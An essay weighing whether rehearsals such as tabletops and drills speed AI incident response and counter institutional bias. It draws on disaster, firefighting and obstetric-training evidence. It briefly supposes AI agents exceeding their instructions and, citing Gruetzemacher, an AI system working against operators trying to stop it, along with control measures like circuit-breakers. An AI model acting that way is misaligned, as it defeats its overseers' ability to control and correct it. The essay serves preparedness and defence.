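# Drills and tabletop exercises for AI incidents: whether rehearsal speeds decisions and reduces institutional bias

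## What exercises are, and what delay and bias mean in a crisis

AI developers and governments hold exercises in which staff rehearse their response to an emergency, such as the theft of a company's most capable model, an AI agent acting outside its instructions, or a hostile group using AI to attack a bank or a power grid. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the catastrophic-risk policy of the company that makes ChatGPT, called for drills to build "muscle memory" and to stress-test the company's default responses against the pressures of its business and culture. The case for such drills is that practice makes the real response faster and protects decisions from those pressures. Either claim could be true without the other, and testing them requires clear definitions of exercise, delay and bias.

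### Types of exercise

Most of the vocabulary for exercises comes from emergency management. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which participants describe what they would do, and operations-based ones, in which they do at least some of it in real time.

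| Exercise | What participants do | What they can practise | What they cannot practise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a fictional scenario with a facilitator | Roles, authority, finding gaps in a plan | Carrying out any step, or learning how long it takes |
| War game | Make moves under set rules, often against another team, and face the consequences | Choices against an opponent who reacts | Using real staff and equipment |
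| Operational drill | Carry out one real task, such as paging the on-call team | Skill and speed at that task, measured against a standard | Deciding whether the task is the right one |
| Functional exercise | Run a command centre in real time while organisers simulate events in the field | Escalation and command decisions under time pressure | Moving people and equipment |
| Full-scale exercise | Move real people and equipment, often across several agencies | The whole response, including hand-offs between agencies | Frequent repetition, because of the cost |

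FEMA calls a war game a "game" and does not require an opposing team. The formats also differ in length. Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types*, a planning sheet from a US hospital network, allots two to four hours to a drill and four to eight hours to a tabletop, while a functional exercise can run for several days.

People use "tabletop" much more loosely than the doctrine does. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of tabletops for ambulance crews and other emergency staff, and found that the term covered three different activities. Two studies had individual responders rehearse a fixed procedure for sorting casualties, seven studies trained teams to make decisions in a realistic scenario, and four tested coordination between agencies. Evidence that tabletops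 work for sorting casualties is therefore weak evidence that they help two agencies share information, and even weaker evidence that they help a board decide to switch off a profitable product.

A tabletop exercise about model theft can establish who has the authority to cut a data centre off from the internet, but only a drill can test whether that person's deputy is able to do it at three in the morning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends both tabletop and operational exercises on scenarios such as model theft and tampering with the systems that train a model.

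### One tabletop from start to finish

The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), a guide for businesses, describes a tabletop exercise that takes an hour and needs three to five people, including a facilitator. In one scenario, a company installs an AI chatbot called Sam, which saves staff time but then starts giving customers misleading information.

The organiser picks the scenario and sends out background reading two weeks before the exercise, but doesn't reveal the scenario until the day so that participants can't prepare their responses. In its doctrine, FEMA also tells planners to write specific, measurable objectives. Its example is a fictional city whose staff must send out a public alert within 15 minutes of first hearing about a chemical spill. An equivalent for Sam might be that the group must name, within ten minutes of the first complaint, the one person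 entitled to turn the chatbot off.

Practitioners complain that organisers often run exercises without a clear plan. In 2026, Billy Hurley of the trade outlet IT Brew quoted the security researcher Brian Donohue as saying that people who do this end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" and have nothing measurable to show for it.

On the day, the facilitator spends ten minutes on the introduction and the scenario, and the group then has ten minutes for a first discussion. Over the next half hour, the facilitator raises the pressure by releasing new pieces of information, called injects, one at a time, such as a customer's public complaint or a call from a lawyer. In larger exercises, FEMA's planners script each inject in a master list with its timing, its recipient and the action they expect that player to take. They also hold a few spare injects in case players stall. Hurley's practitioners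 also like obstacles unrelated to the attack, such as a chief information officer stuck in a lift.

The facilitator is most useful when participants have to make decisions. If a participant says "we would check the policy", the National AI Centre's guide tells the facilitator to ask which policy, who owns it and where the company keeps it. Presumably, nobody knows quite often, which is itself a finding. The guide also requires a no-blame rule, because people who expect a reprimand will defend the plan and hide its flaws.

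The group spends the last ten minutes on an after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened, why, and what to change. It lists up to three governance problems and agrees on one to three actions that it could realistically take within a few months. FEMA's process has more steps. Players discuss the exercise immediately afterwards in what emergency managers call a hotwash. Evaluators then compare what the players did with what the plan required and look for the root cause of each gap. Each fix gets an owner and a deadline at a later meeting, and someone tracks it until it is finished. These fixes can still be minor, such as holding a seminar, which is the FEMA doctrine's model example of a corrective action.

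Tabletop exercises are limited in what they can show about speed because the facilitator tells participants what is wrong, so nobody has to discover it. The next development comes after five minutes, when in a real incident it might come after a sleepless night. A tabletop can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't measure how many hours that would delay the response.

### Where the hours go

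Response latency is the time from the first available sign of an incident to effective action. A sign is available once a log records it, even if no one reads the log until days later. Five stages follow.

- Detection ends when a person or a monitoring system notices the sign.
- Recognition ends when someone understands that the sign means an incident and is not a glitch.
- Escalation ends when the news reaches a person with the authority to act.
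- Decision ends when that person chooses what to do.
- Execution ends when the action takes effect.

A company can contain an incident within an hour but take months to tell outsiders, such as a regulator or the affected customers, so delay in disclosure is separate from delay in containment.

Published frameworks for AI incidents divide the work in a similar way, but they list tasks without timings. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses detection, verification, response and recovery, a sequence close to the one that the US standards agency NIST recommends for ordinary computer security incidents. Splitting the human part of the response into recognition, escalation and decision is useful because different remedies act on different stages. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, advises company directors to write down thresholds for escalation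 so that staff do not overlook ambiguous AI failures, which is a remedy for slow recognition and escalation. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes immediate escalation whenever a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are stolen or its developer loses control of it, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Under such a rule, staff would tell someone senior without first spending hours working out how serious the incident is.

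An example with invented numbers shows how much the division matters. At midnight, a company's network log records an unusual transfer of data out of the building. Someone is copying a model's weights.

| Stage | Hours without practice | Hours with practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 6 | 6 |
| Recognition | 3 | 3 |
| Escalation | 5 | 2.5 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Execution | 1 | 1 |
| **Time to action** | **23** | **16.5** |
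| Notifying outsiders | 24 | 24 |

Without practice, an engineer notices the transfer at six in the morning and works out by nine that it is a theft. At two in the afternoon, the news reaches an executive who can act. The executive decides at ten that night to cut off access, and the cut takes effect at eleven, 23 hours after the first sign at midnight. Outsiders hear about it 24 hours after that.

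Suppose that exercises halve the time for escalation and decision, the two stages that a tabletop rehearses most directly. The company saves 2.5 hours on escalation and 4 on decision, for a total of 6.5 hours, or 28% of the time to action. Detection takes as long as before, so its share of the time to action rises from 26% to 36%. Outsiders wait 40.5 hours instead of 47, an improvement of only 14%.

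Even if practice made escalation and decision instantaneous, the company would still need 10 hours to act. If the log entry had sat unread for six days instead of six hours, the same saving of 6.5 hours would cut the time to action by about 4%. How much an exercise can speed up a response depends heavily on how long the organisation takes to notice the problem, and most exercises begin after the problem has been noticed.

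All of these times are too slow for some incidents. Gruetzemacher points out that certain kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, in which case shortening a meeting by hours would not help.

### Institutional bias

Eight hours is a long time for one decision, and the executive in the example may not have spent it thinking. Cutting off access might have meant taking a product offline the day before a launch, which would have been a reason to delay. Institutional bias is a systematic lean in an organisation's decisions that comes from its incentives, culture, hierarchy or standing assumptions rather than from the facts of the case.

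Institutional bias is different from individual cognitive bias. An engineer who clings to the first explanation that came to mind has an individual bias, and will probably do the same at the next employer. A rough test is to imagine replacing everyone in the room with equally competent strangers who have the same job titles, bonuses and reporting lines. If the decision would still be skewed in the same direction, the bias is institutional.

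The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how this works in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). She argued that people in organisations mostly follow rules and routines, and that the organisation shapes which options they notice and what seems reasonable. They can therefore make a terrible decision in good faith. She rejected the view of managers as "amoral calculators" who weigh the profit from breaking a rule against the likely penalty, citing a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies in which only two showed any careful weighing of costs and benefits. If she is right, warning individuals about bias will not do much by itself, and an exercise would have to change the routines.

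Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The case shows three forms of institutional bias.

Commercial or political stakes are the most familiar source of institutional bias. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. The country was watching a schoolteacher go into space, and NASA pressed the company to agree to the launch. It was 36°F at liftoff. An AI developer faces a comparable imbalance, since withdrawing a model harms the company immediately, while the harm from waiting is uncertain and may fall on somebody else.

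Deference to hierarchy let managers overrule the engineers, who knew the most about the seals. In any crisis, the first person to see a warning sign is likely to be fairly junior, and the warning has to pass through more senior people who would rather it were not true.

The third form is the gradual acceptance of warning signs, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had seen trouble with the O-rings on earlier flights. They added a heat-resistant putty, and each safe return of the shuttle made the problem look more like an acceptable risk. Vaughan wrote in her 1996 book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, that engineers and managers together built up an understanding that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of the book, adds that knowledge was held in separate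 and rather secretive groups, and that the culture led people to explain away unwelcome test results.

Pressure and rank may be enough to explain what happened the night before the launch, but not why the engineers still lacked the data to convince anyone after years of trouble with the seals. The problem also persisted after the people involved had left. In 2003, seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam struck its wing, and the accident board, which included Vaughan, reached findings similar to those on Challenger.

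Planning for the last crisis is a fourth form, and it can result from good practice. FEMA tells planners to study the after-action reports of earlier exercises and real incidents before they design a new exercise. This helps organisations avoid repeating known mistakes, but it also favours emergencies that somebody has already written up. FEMA's doctrine partly offsets this by including risk assessments, which can cover events that have never happened. Even so, a planner with a thick file on ransomware and a single page on rogue agents will find the ransomware exercise much easier to write.

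### When the fast response is the wrong one

Speed and sound judgement do not always improve together. Exercises build speed largely by settling a default response, the action an organisation takes unless someone decides otherwise. A default is fast because it skips the deliberation in which someone might have noticed that the case was different.

During a missile-attack drill on January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the whole state a real alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, described the events to the US Senate on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks. The recording that opened the drill contained the words "exercise exercise exercise" but also "this is not a drill", and the officer on duty believed the second phrase. The day supervisor was out of the room, having misunderstood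 which shift would run the drill, and the agency's procedures let one person send a live alert alone. Broadcasters and mobile networks relayed the alert within seconds, as their systems require, with no discretion to question it.

Every step up to that point was quick, but withdrawing the alert was slow. Staff realised the mistake almost immediately, according to an early FCC statement, but the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* puts the first authoritative notice on social media 13 minutes after the alert and the formal correction 38 minutes after it. The drill's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert.

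Hawaii is an imperfect example, because the officer misheard or misunderstood a message and deliberation elsewhere could not have helped. The remedy is still instructive. McGinnis recommended that a second qualified person approve any alert that would reach a large part of the population. That check would stop a false alarm, but it would also delay the warning in a real attack.

AI incidents raise the same difficulty in a less obvious form. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, in which automated systems compound one another's errors, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For an accident, a good default is to trip a circuit-breaker, fix the fault and restart. A team that had drilled only for accidents might do the same against an adversary, and restarting before responders have removed the threat would recreate the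 original problem.

A plan's default action can also be biased. Suppose a company writes its plan before any incident, and the sales department secures a clause that keeps the product running while staff investigate. Drilling that plan will shorten the meeting where staff decide what to do, and they won't feel any commercial pressure because the plan already favors sales.

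## What supporters and critics say exercises achieve

Supporters disagree about what exercises are for. Some believe that practice makes people quicker, and others that exercises reveal faults in plans. Sceptics say that exercises mainly reassure the organisations that hold them, or that clear rules and automatic shut-offs would do more good.

### Practice makes people faster

Teams can do much of the work of an emergency beforehand. A team that has rehearsed has already established who is in charge, found the right phone numbers and agreed on what to do first. *Exercises*, a 2012 page of official US guidance, reports that reviews of real incidents often credit exercises as the best preparation a team can have. These reviews are testimony, though, and nobody can tell how much time the practice saved without comparing the team to a similar one that had not exercised.

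The psychologist Gary Klein supplied a second argument, about how experienced people think. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. The researchers had expected to hear about hard choices, but the commanders mostly denied having made any. The commanders compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, they recognised a familiar type of situation and knew the usual response.

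Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, described three levels of the recognition-primed decision model. At the simplest level, a commander matches the scene to a familiar pattern, which tells him what to watch for, what he can hope to achieve and what to do. If some detail doesn't fit, he looks for another explanation. If he is unsure whether an action will work, he imagines carrying it out, adjusts it to fix any problems, and drops it only if he can't fix them. He considers one option at a time and takes the first that is good enough, which may not be the best. About 80% of the decisions took less than a minute.

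In one case, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and was oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the combination of heat, sound and the water's effect didn't match earlier fires.

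By this argument, in the imaginary theft of a model's weights, an engineer who had worked through many simulated thefts would recognise the midnight transfer as a theft, and an executive who had done the same would cut off access in less than eight hours. Practice might also reduce bias, because commercial pressure acts on people while they deliberate, and they would deliberate less.

The firefighting study supports only part of this. Its commanders had learned from real fires, and all had at least 12 years of experience. They described their decisions from memory, and the researchers studied how they decided, not whether they decided correctly. The study also includes an exception, a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, several departments were involved, and at first nobody was clearly in command.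 Many of the decisions involved consultation and took hours.

A company's first theft of a frontier model would probably be more like the pumping station fire than a house fire. Possible causes of the delay at the pumping station include the strangeness of the fire and the lack of a commander. An exercise can establish who is in command in one afternoon, but building the pattern recognition of a 23-year veteran takes far longer, if exercises can do it at all.

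Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for showing how often intuitive judgement fails. They agreed that intuition is reliable only if the environment is predictable and the person has had enough opportunity to learn its regularities. They cite an estimate that chess masters know between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate. In a tabletop exercise the feedback comes from a script, so participants learn what the scenario's author thinks would happen. If the author has misjudged how a rogue agent behaves, the exercise will teach participants the same mistake.

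Participants may not notice, because confidence is a poor guide to skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he still felt sure after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

Klein recommends better training, especially after-action reviews that work out what people misread and why. He looked at 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause. Another cause was that people had the information they needed but explained each warning away, much as NASA and its contractor did with the O-rings. Practice is a more obvious remedy for inexperience than for explaining warnings away, which experienced people also do.

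Recent calls for AI exercises draw on both arguments for practice. *AI Security Priorities* recommends exercises partly to clarify who has authority to decide and to make staff familiar with the response. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, an interest they disclose. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that AI companies, computing providers and government agencies should hold regular tabletops so that staff remember the emergency protocols and the lessons of past close calls. If staff do forget these without practice, a single exercise is not enough, and response times should gradually rise again in the months after it.

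*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring the results of exercises. One team would attack and another defend in scenarios such as an insider trying to steal data through a developer's internal AI agent. Organisers would record how long the defenders took to assess the problem, how long the intruder remained inside, how widely defenders adopted the countermeasures, and how good their disclosure to outsiders was. These measurements could confirm or refute the improvement that most other calls for exercises assume.

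### Exercises find faults in plans

Many emergency planners make the more modest claim that an exercise tests the plan rather than the people. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) says that a plan cannot be relied on until an exercise has shown that it works. On this view, exercises are useful because they reveal gaps in the plan. A tabletop on model theft might reveal that only the chief executive may disconnect a data centre, that the cloud provider's emergency number reaches a salesperson, and that staff must escalate "serious" incidents but have no definition of serious.

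Finding these gaps saves time only when the company fixes them by naming a deputy, getting a better phone number and writing a definition. The company would become equally fast if an auditor had found the same gaps by reading the plan. Once someone has made the fixes, participants could forget the exercise by the following week without doing any harm.

Training people and improving a plan call for different exercises. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, says tabletops should be informal and "stress-free". A relaxed setting makes it easier to admit that nobody knows who owns the plan, but it is poor practice for making decisions while frightened and short of sleep. Planners who want skilled people should add pressure and repeat the exercise. Those who want a better plan should make it easy to speak candidly and then change the scenario, since running the same one twice will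 mostly reveal the same gaps.

The Cabinet Office warns that an exercise that demonstrates a perfect plan wastes an opportunity to test something else. It advises organisers who learn nothing from an exercise to ask whether they designed the right one. It also tells them to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to expect good events more often than they happen, by adjusting their estimates in light of the evidence.

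Exercises can also reveal institutional bias if the scenario includes conditions that would bring it out. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, uses a method from industries such as aviation to work out how an AI company's safeguards could fail. In one hypothetical case, staff delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure, and the security team has no authority to insist. Mylius suggests that companies share such cases with governments for use in tabletop exercises. An exercise based on this case would turn a vague worry about culture into a specific problem that somebody could fix, which is that the head of security can't overrule the head of research.

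But in many companies, the people who choose that scenario and write up the findings report to the managers whose priorities caused the problem. A finding that the sales department has too much power may well be softened to "improve communication between teams", while a list of missing phone numbers will pass review.

### Exercises reassure outsiders

The bleakest account comes from the sociologist Lee Clarke, whose *Mission Improbable* (1999) studied plans for rebuilding society after nuclear war, evacuating whole regions after a reactor meltdown and cleaning up huge oil spills. He called them "fantasy documents". Organisations write such plans for disasters they have no experience of managing and perhaps no means of managing. The plans can't guide a response, but organisations can use them to assure regulators, neighbours and themselves that someone has the risk under control.

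In University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay on the 2010 BP oil spill, Clarke allowed that companies and governments may well believe what they promise. Their plans usually become fantasy when planners assume that something that works on a small scale, such as collecting oil in sheltered water, will work with little change on a large spill in the open sea.

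Clarke's main case was Alaska. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that in 1977, fishermen in Valdez asked whether anyone could control a large spill. Industry officials assured them that it was possible, and a Chevron researcher added that the industry couldn't spill enough oil in Prince William Sound to harm the fish. Clarke found equally optimistic estimates in the industry's planning documents. Of 4,000 spilled barrels, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimming vessels would collect 1,000, and another 1,000 would disperse. The remaining 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover all but 100. Clarke counted a response as successful if it recovered a fifth of the oil, and by his account nobody had ever managed that on open water.

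Shortly after midnight on March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound. Skinner and Reilly (1989), in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, reported to the president that six contingency plans were in force. The main one belonged to Alyeska, the oil companies' consortium that ran the terminal, and included a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons, close to the actual spill of over 10 million. The plan set a target of five hours for the first response, but the first equipment took more than ten hours to arrive. Alyeska's response barge was damaged, Exxon's plan did not mention Alyeska's, and confusion over command further delayed the clean-up.

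Alyeska had also held several of the exercises that its plan required. One critique of them was that the company's coordinator needed to be at the site of a spill, but on the day of the actual spill he did not go there with the Coast Guard. The State of Alaska had also recommended changes to the plan after an exercise. Skinner and Reilly concluded that Alyeska had not made adequate use of these critiques, and that the plans had "an unreal quality" and arguably fed a dangerous complacency.

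The five-hour target supports Clarke's argument more than the failure to meet it does. The ship lost 10.1 million gallons of oil within five hours, so responders who arrived on time would have found nearly all of it already in the water, and their equipment could not have coped with it. An AI developer could likewise rehearse its response to the theft of a model's weights and get faster every year, even though no response will retrieve the weights once copies are on someone else's computers. An exercise that ended with the weights recovered would be a fantasy in Clarke's sense.

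The argument also explains why an organisation would keep holding exercises without acting on the findings, which the other accounts do not easily explain. If the purpose is to have held an exercise, the work is done when the exercise ends. Outside assessors can unintentionally encourage this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats having held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024 as one sign of a capacity to respond to incidents. It also looks for emergency plans, coordination between agencies and the handling of real incidents, but the exercise criterion gives equal credit to a rigorous exercise and a ceremonial one.

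Clarke wrote mostly about plans, however, and exercises can show that a plan is a fantasy as well as make it look credible. Alyeska's exercises did produce useful criticism, and Skinner and Reilly recommended more exercises, realistic enough to strain the whole response. Clarke also didn't think that all preparation is for show. In an interview with Grist (2010), he praised the airlines, where staff can report hazards anonymously and without fear of punishment, and said that the chemical industry plans fairly well. His explanation for the oil industry's plans was partly political. An honest plan would have admitted that nobody could do much about a large spill, and neither the companies nor their regulators wanted to say so. One man who heard him speak told him privately that "we kind of have to pretend that we can do something about it."

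### Other measures do the job better

Other critics accept that delay and bias are problems but doubt that rehearsal is the best solution. If an executive takes eight hours to decide, an organisation can train the executive to decide faster or remove the need for the decision.

A pre-agreed trigger is an observable condition, set in advance, that requires an organisation to take a specific action. For example, nuclear plants declare an emergency when a reading passes a set level. Delegated authority lets the engineer on duty act without finding an executive, and an automatic cut-off needs no person. In continuous testing, people attack a company's safeguards throughout the year to find weaknesses sooner than an annual event would. OpenAI cited continuous testing in 2025 when it gave drills a lower priority.

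In the hypothetical theft, escalation and decision took 13 of the 23 hours. A rule that let the duty engineer cut off access as soon as she recognised a theft would save nearly all 13, about twice what practice was supposed to save by halving them. The rule would also settle the conflict with the product launch months earlier, when no particular launch was at stake.

Carrying out a response is often easy. In February 2024, for example, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after problems with the content. If a company can switch off a feature that quickly once it has decided to, the decision is the part worth automating. Gruetzemacher compares automatic circuit-breakers for AI to trading halts in a falling stock market and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, and argues that companies could install them now with little political difficulty. For an AI system that works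 against its operators, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, which people must authorise. He also suggests that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown of computer networks if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can survive it. Protecting those supplies reduces the harm a shutdown would do, which rehearsal cannot do.

Prince William Sound shows a weakness in this approach. The regional plan already allowed the Coast Guard's coordinator to approve chemical dispersants, which break up oil, in certain areas without waiting for other agencies. Skinner and Reilly thought that such planning could greatly improve decisions. Yet Alyeska acknowledged in its plan that dispersants would be hard to apply, partly because the equipment had to come from Arizona. Advance approval is of little use if nobody has checked that the approved action can be carried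 out, and an operational drill is a good way to check.

A company under commercial pressure can also set a trigger's threshold so high that nothing ever crosses it, or override the rule when something does. And a trigger fails if nobody detects the warning sign, or if the emergency is one that nobody thought to describe.

### Where the views part

| View | Measured times | Biased choices | Repeated failures |
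| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice makes people faster | Escalation and decision speed up even if the plan stays the same, then slow down as people forget | Fewer, because a rehearsed default leaves less time for pressure to act | Rarer as exercises accumulate |
| Exercises find faults in plans | No change until someone fixes the faults | Fewer only if a fix changes the rules or who has authority | Continue wherever fixes remain undone |
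| Exercises reassure outsiders | No change, although confidence rises | Continue, because scenarios avoid embarrassing choices | The same findings appear in report after report |
| Other measures work better | Large savings wherever a rule or machine acts, with or without exercises | Fewer on the day, but bias may move into the choice of thresholds | End in the cases that a rule covers and continue elsewhere |

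Exercises usually give teams practice and also lead to corrections in the response plan, so a faster response afterwards is weak evidence that practice itself speeds decisions. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the corrected plan to a team that had never exercised and the old plan to a team that had. If the unpractised team were as fast as a team with both practice and the corrected plan, the corrections would explain the improvement. If the practised team were faster than unpractised teams using the old plan, practice itself would have helped.

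Researchers would need more than decision times to tell whether exercises correct bias or let teams practise it. They would have to test teams in scenarios where the facts clearly favour a shutdown and in others where they clearly don't, and check whether the teams' choices follow the facts or the company's interests.

Participants who improve in exercises may not perform better in real incidents, because cutting off a fictional product has no real consequences and they know the exercise will end on schedule. Clarke would expect the improvement to disappear in the first real emergency, while people who believe in practice expect at least part of it to last. Fixes to the plan should carry over more easily, because a deputy who has been given authority to act still has it during a real incident.

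Whether substitutes for exercises are enough depends on how many emergencies people can describe in advance. The theft of a model's weights is a fairly clear trigger, but if an agent slightly exceeds its instructions, somebody will have to judge how serious that is.

Most of the available evidence comes from other fields, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest. Findings about how experts recognize familiar situations may not apply well, because they draw on people like fire commanders, who have seen hundreds of house fires, and no AI company has dealt with hundreds of thefts of its best model. Evidence on how to reach the right person at three in the morning may be more useful, since that task is much the same in a hospital as in an AI company.

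## Whether practised hospitals and emergency services respond faster

The best evidence comes from maternity wards. Some obstetric emergencies happen often enough to be counted, staff record the time of each step, and hospitals can compare records from before and after they began training their teams. There is much less evidence for ambulance services and disaster planning, because major disasters are rare and most research on preparing for them relies on questionnaires that people filled in after an exercise.

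### Timings from real emergencies

In umbilical cord prolapse, the cord slips out ahead of the baby, who can then squeeze it and cut off its own oxygen. Under the Irish health service (HSE)'s *National Clinical Practice Guideline Umbilical Cord Prolapse*, whoever finds the prolapse immediately calls a senior midwife, the most senior obstetrician available, an anaesthetist, a neonatologist and the operating theatre team. Someone holds the baby up off the cord by hand, and the team delivers by the fastest safe method, usually a caesarean.

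Siassakos and colleagues published the best-known study of practising for umbilical cord prolapse in 2009. They searched the records of a large British maternity unit for cases before and after it introduced team training in 2000, and found 34 from 1993 to 1999 and 28 from 2001 to 2007. The median time from diagnosis to delivery fell from 25 minutes to 14.5, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. In *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, a review of research on the course, Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025) add that staff took steps to relieve pressure on the cord in 82% of the later cases, up from 35% of the earlier ones.

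PROMPT sessions are operational drills, not tabletops. Midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists who work together train as a team, carrying out the steps on an actor or a mannequin.

HSE cites the British result in recommending regular simulation, but the study's design is weak. It covers one hospital over 14 years with no comparison hospital, so the effect of any other change in staffing, equipment or anaesthetic practice would look like an effect of training. Papageorgiou and colleagues are also not neutral, since their own hospital in Hannover adopted PROMPT in 2017. They write that adverse outcomes there fell substantially, but nerve injuries in one kind of difficult birth went from 7 in 48 cases to 1 in 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

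Later before-and-after studies disagree. *Impact of simulation training on decision to delivery interval in cord prolapse* (2021) found that the average time from decision to delivery at an Australian specialist maternity unit fell by 4.1 minutes (plausible range 1.9 to 6.2) after the unit introduced simulation training, adjusting for whether the patient was public or private and whether the birth happened out of hours. *The effect of a multidisciplinary obstetric emergency team training program* (Copson, Calvert and colleagues, 2016) had more cases than the British study, 31 before training and 64 after, and found no difference in the time from diagnosis to delivery. Staff kept better records of the emergencies after training, but more babies were in poor condition five minutes after birth.

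Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Effect of in situ simulation training for emergency caesarean section*. They compared two sites of one hospital in Hefei, China, over the same two years. Only the main site ran drills, in rounds held twice a year. In each drill, a midwife discovered a prolapsed cord on a mannequin and rang the ward's real alarm. The doctors who answered did their usual jobs while the team leader timed them.

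In real emergencies, the trained site took an average of 8.1 minutes from the decision to operate to the birth (26 cases), while the untrained site took 11.0 minutes (19 cases). The whole difference arose before the first incision, after which both sites took about 2.2 minutes.

Training was not assigned to the sites at random, and staff at the main site may have been quicker anyway. There is also an error in the reported averages. The time to the incision plus the time from incision to birth should equal the total, but the sum is about half a minute too long at the trained site and a minute too long at the untrained one. These discrepancies are smaller than the gap between the sites' summed times, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

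The four studies measure response time from different starting points. The Hefei and 2021 Australian studies measure from the doctor's decision to operate, so they cover only the time taken to carry it out, and both found an improvement. The British study and the one by Copson and colleagues measure from diagnosis, which adds the call for help and the decision itself, and they reached opposite results. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that drills speed up the physical work of getting a patient into surgery, but the evidence is mixed on whether they speed up the call for help and the decision to operate.

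None of this research separates the effects of practice from those of better plans. PROMPT provides hospitals with checklists, decision charts and documentation forms as well as rehearsals. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier series of 40 simulations in which staff had trouble finding the drugs and equipment they needed, and the organisers then worked on solutions.

### What randomised trials found

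Randomised trials would provide stronger evidence, but the large ones have mostly measured patient outcomes rather than how quickly staff acted. Papageorgiou and colleagues summarise a Cochrane review of 11 randomised trials of interactive emergency training, covering about 2,000 health workers and more than 300,000 patients. Training may have made little or no difference to survival, and its effects on how staff organised care were very uncertain. The trials differed too much for the reviewers to combine them into one estimate.

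In THISTLE, a Scottish trial, researchers introduced PROMPT to 12 maternity units in random order and tracked the Apgar score, a rating out of ten of a newborn's condition. Across about 87,000 births, the share of babies scoring below 7 at five minutes rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it. A large benefit should have been visible in these crude figures, but they do not prove that the training did harm. Because units joined one by one, more of the later births happened in trained units, so a general worsening over time would look like an effect of the training.

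Supporters of PROMPT reply that it works only if hospitals use the authentic materials, include teamwork training and repeat the course every year with all the professions together. They may be right, since a poorly delivered course is a poor test of the programme. But this explanation is easy to give after a disappointing trial, so anyone who relies on it should say beforehand what counts as proper delivery.

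Another possibility is that the minutes saved by training make little difference to the baby. *Decision-to-delivery interval and neonatal outcomes in intrapartum umbilical cord prolapse* examined 12 years of cases at a specialist hospital and found no significant correlation between the time from decision to delivery and the acidity of the cord blood, a sign of oxygen shortage. But in a Ugandan study that the paper cites, where some delays were much longer, 54% of babies died when delivery came more than an hour after the decision, compared with 12% when it came within half an hour.

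HSE recommends delivery within 30 minutes of diagnosis, and the British unit's median was already 25 minutes before training. Babies seemed to do better after the training, with fewer low Apgar scores and fewer admissions to intensive care, but neither difference was statistically significant. Saving time helps most when a delay is long enough to cause harm but not so long that all the harm has already occurred.

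### Timings inside simulations

Researchers can time far more teams if they use simulated patients. They often simulate eclampsia, a dangerous kind of seizure in pregnancy, because it is treated with a standard drug, magnesium sulphate. Papageorgiou and colleagues describe a British trial in which, before training, 14 of 23 teams gave the drug, while afterwards 22 of 24 did, and 2.5 minutes sooner. The trial was randomised only to compare training in local hospitals with training at a simulation centre, so the 2.5-minute gain is another before-and-after result, and some of it may come from taking the same test twice.

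*Does Multidisciplinary Team Simulation-Based Training Improve Obstetric Emergencies Skills?* similarly found that teams took less time to resolve a simulated haemorrhage after training.

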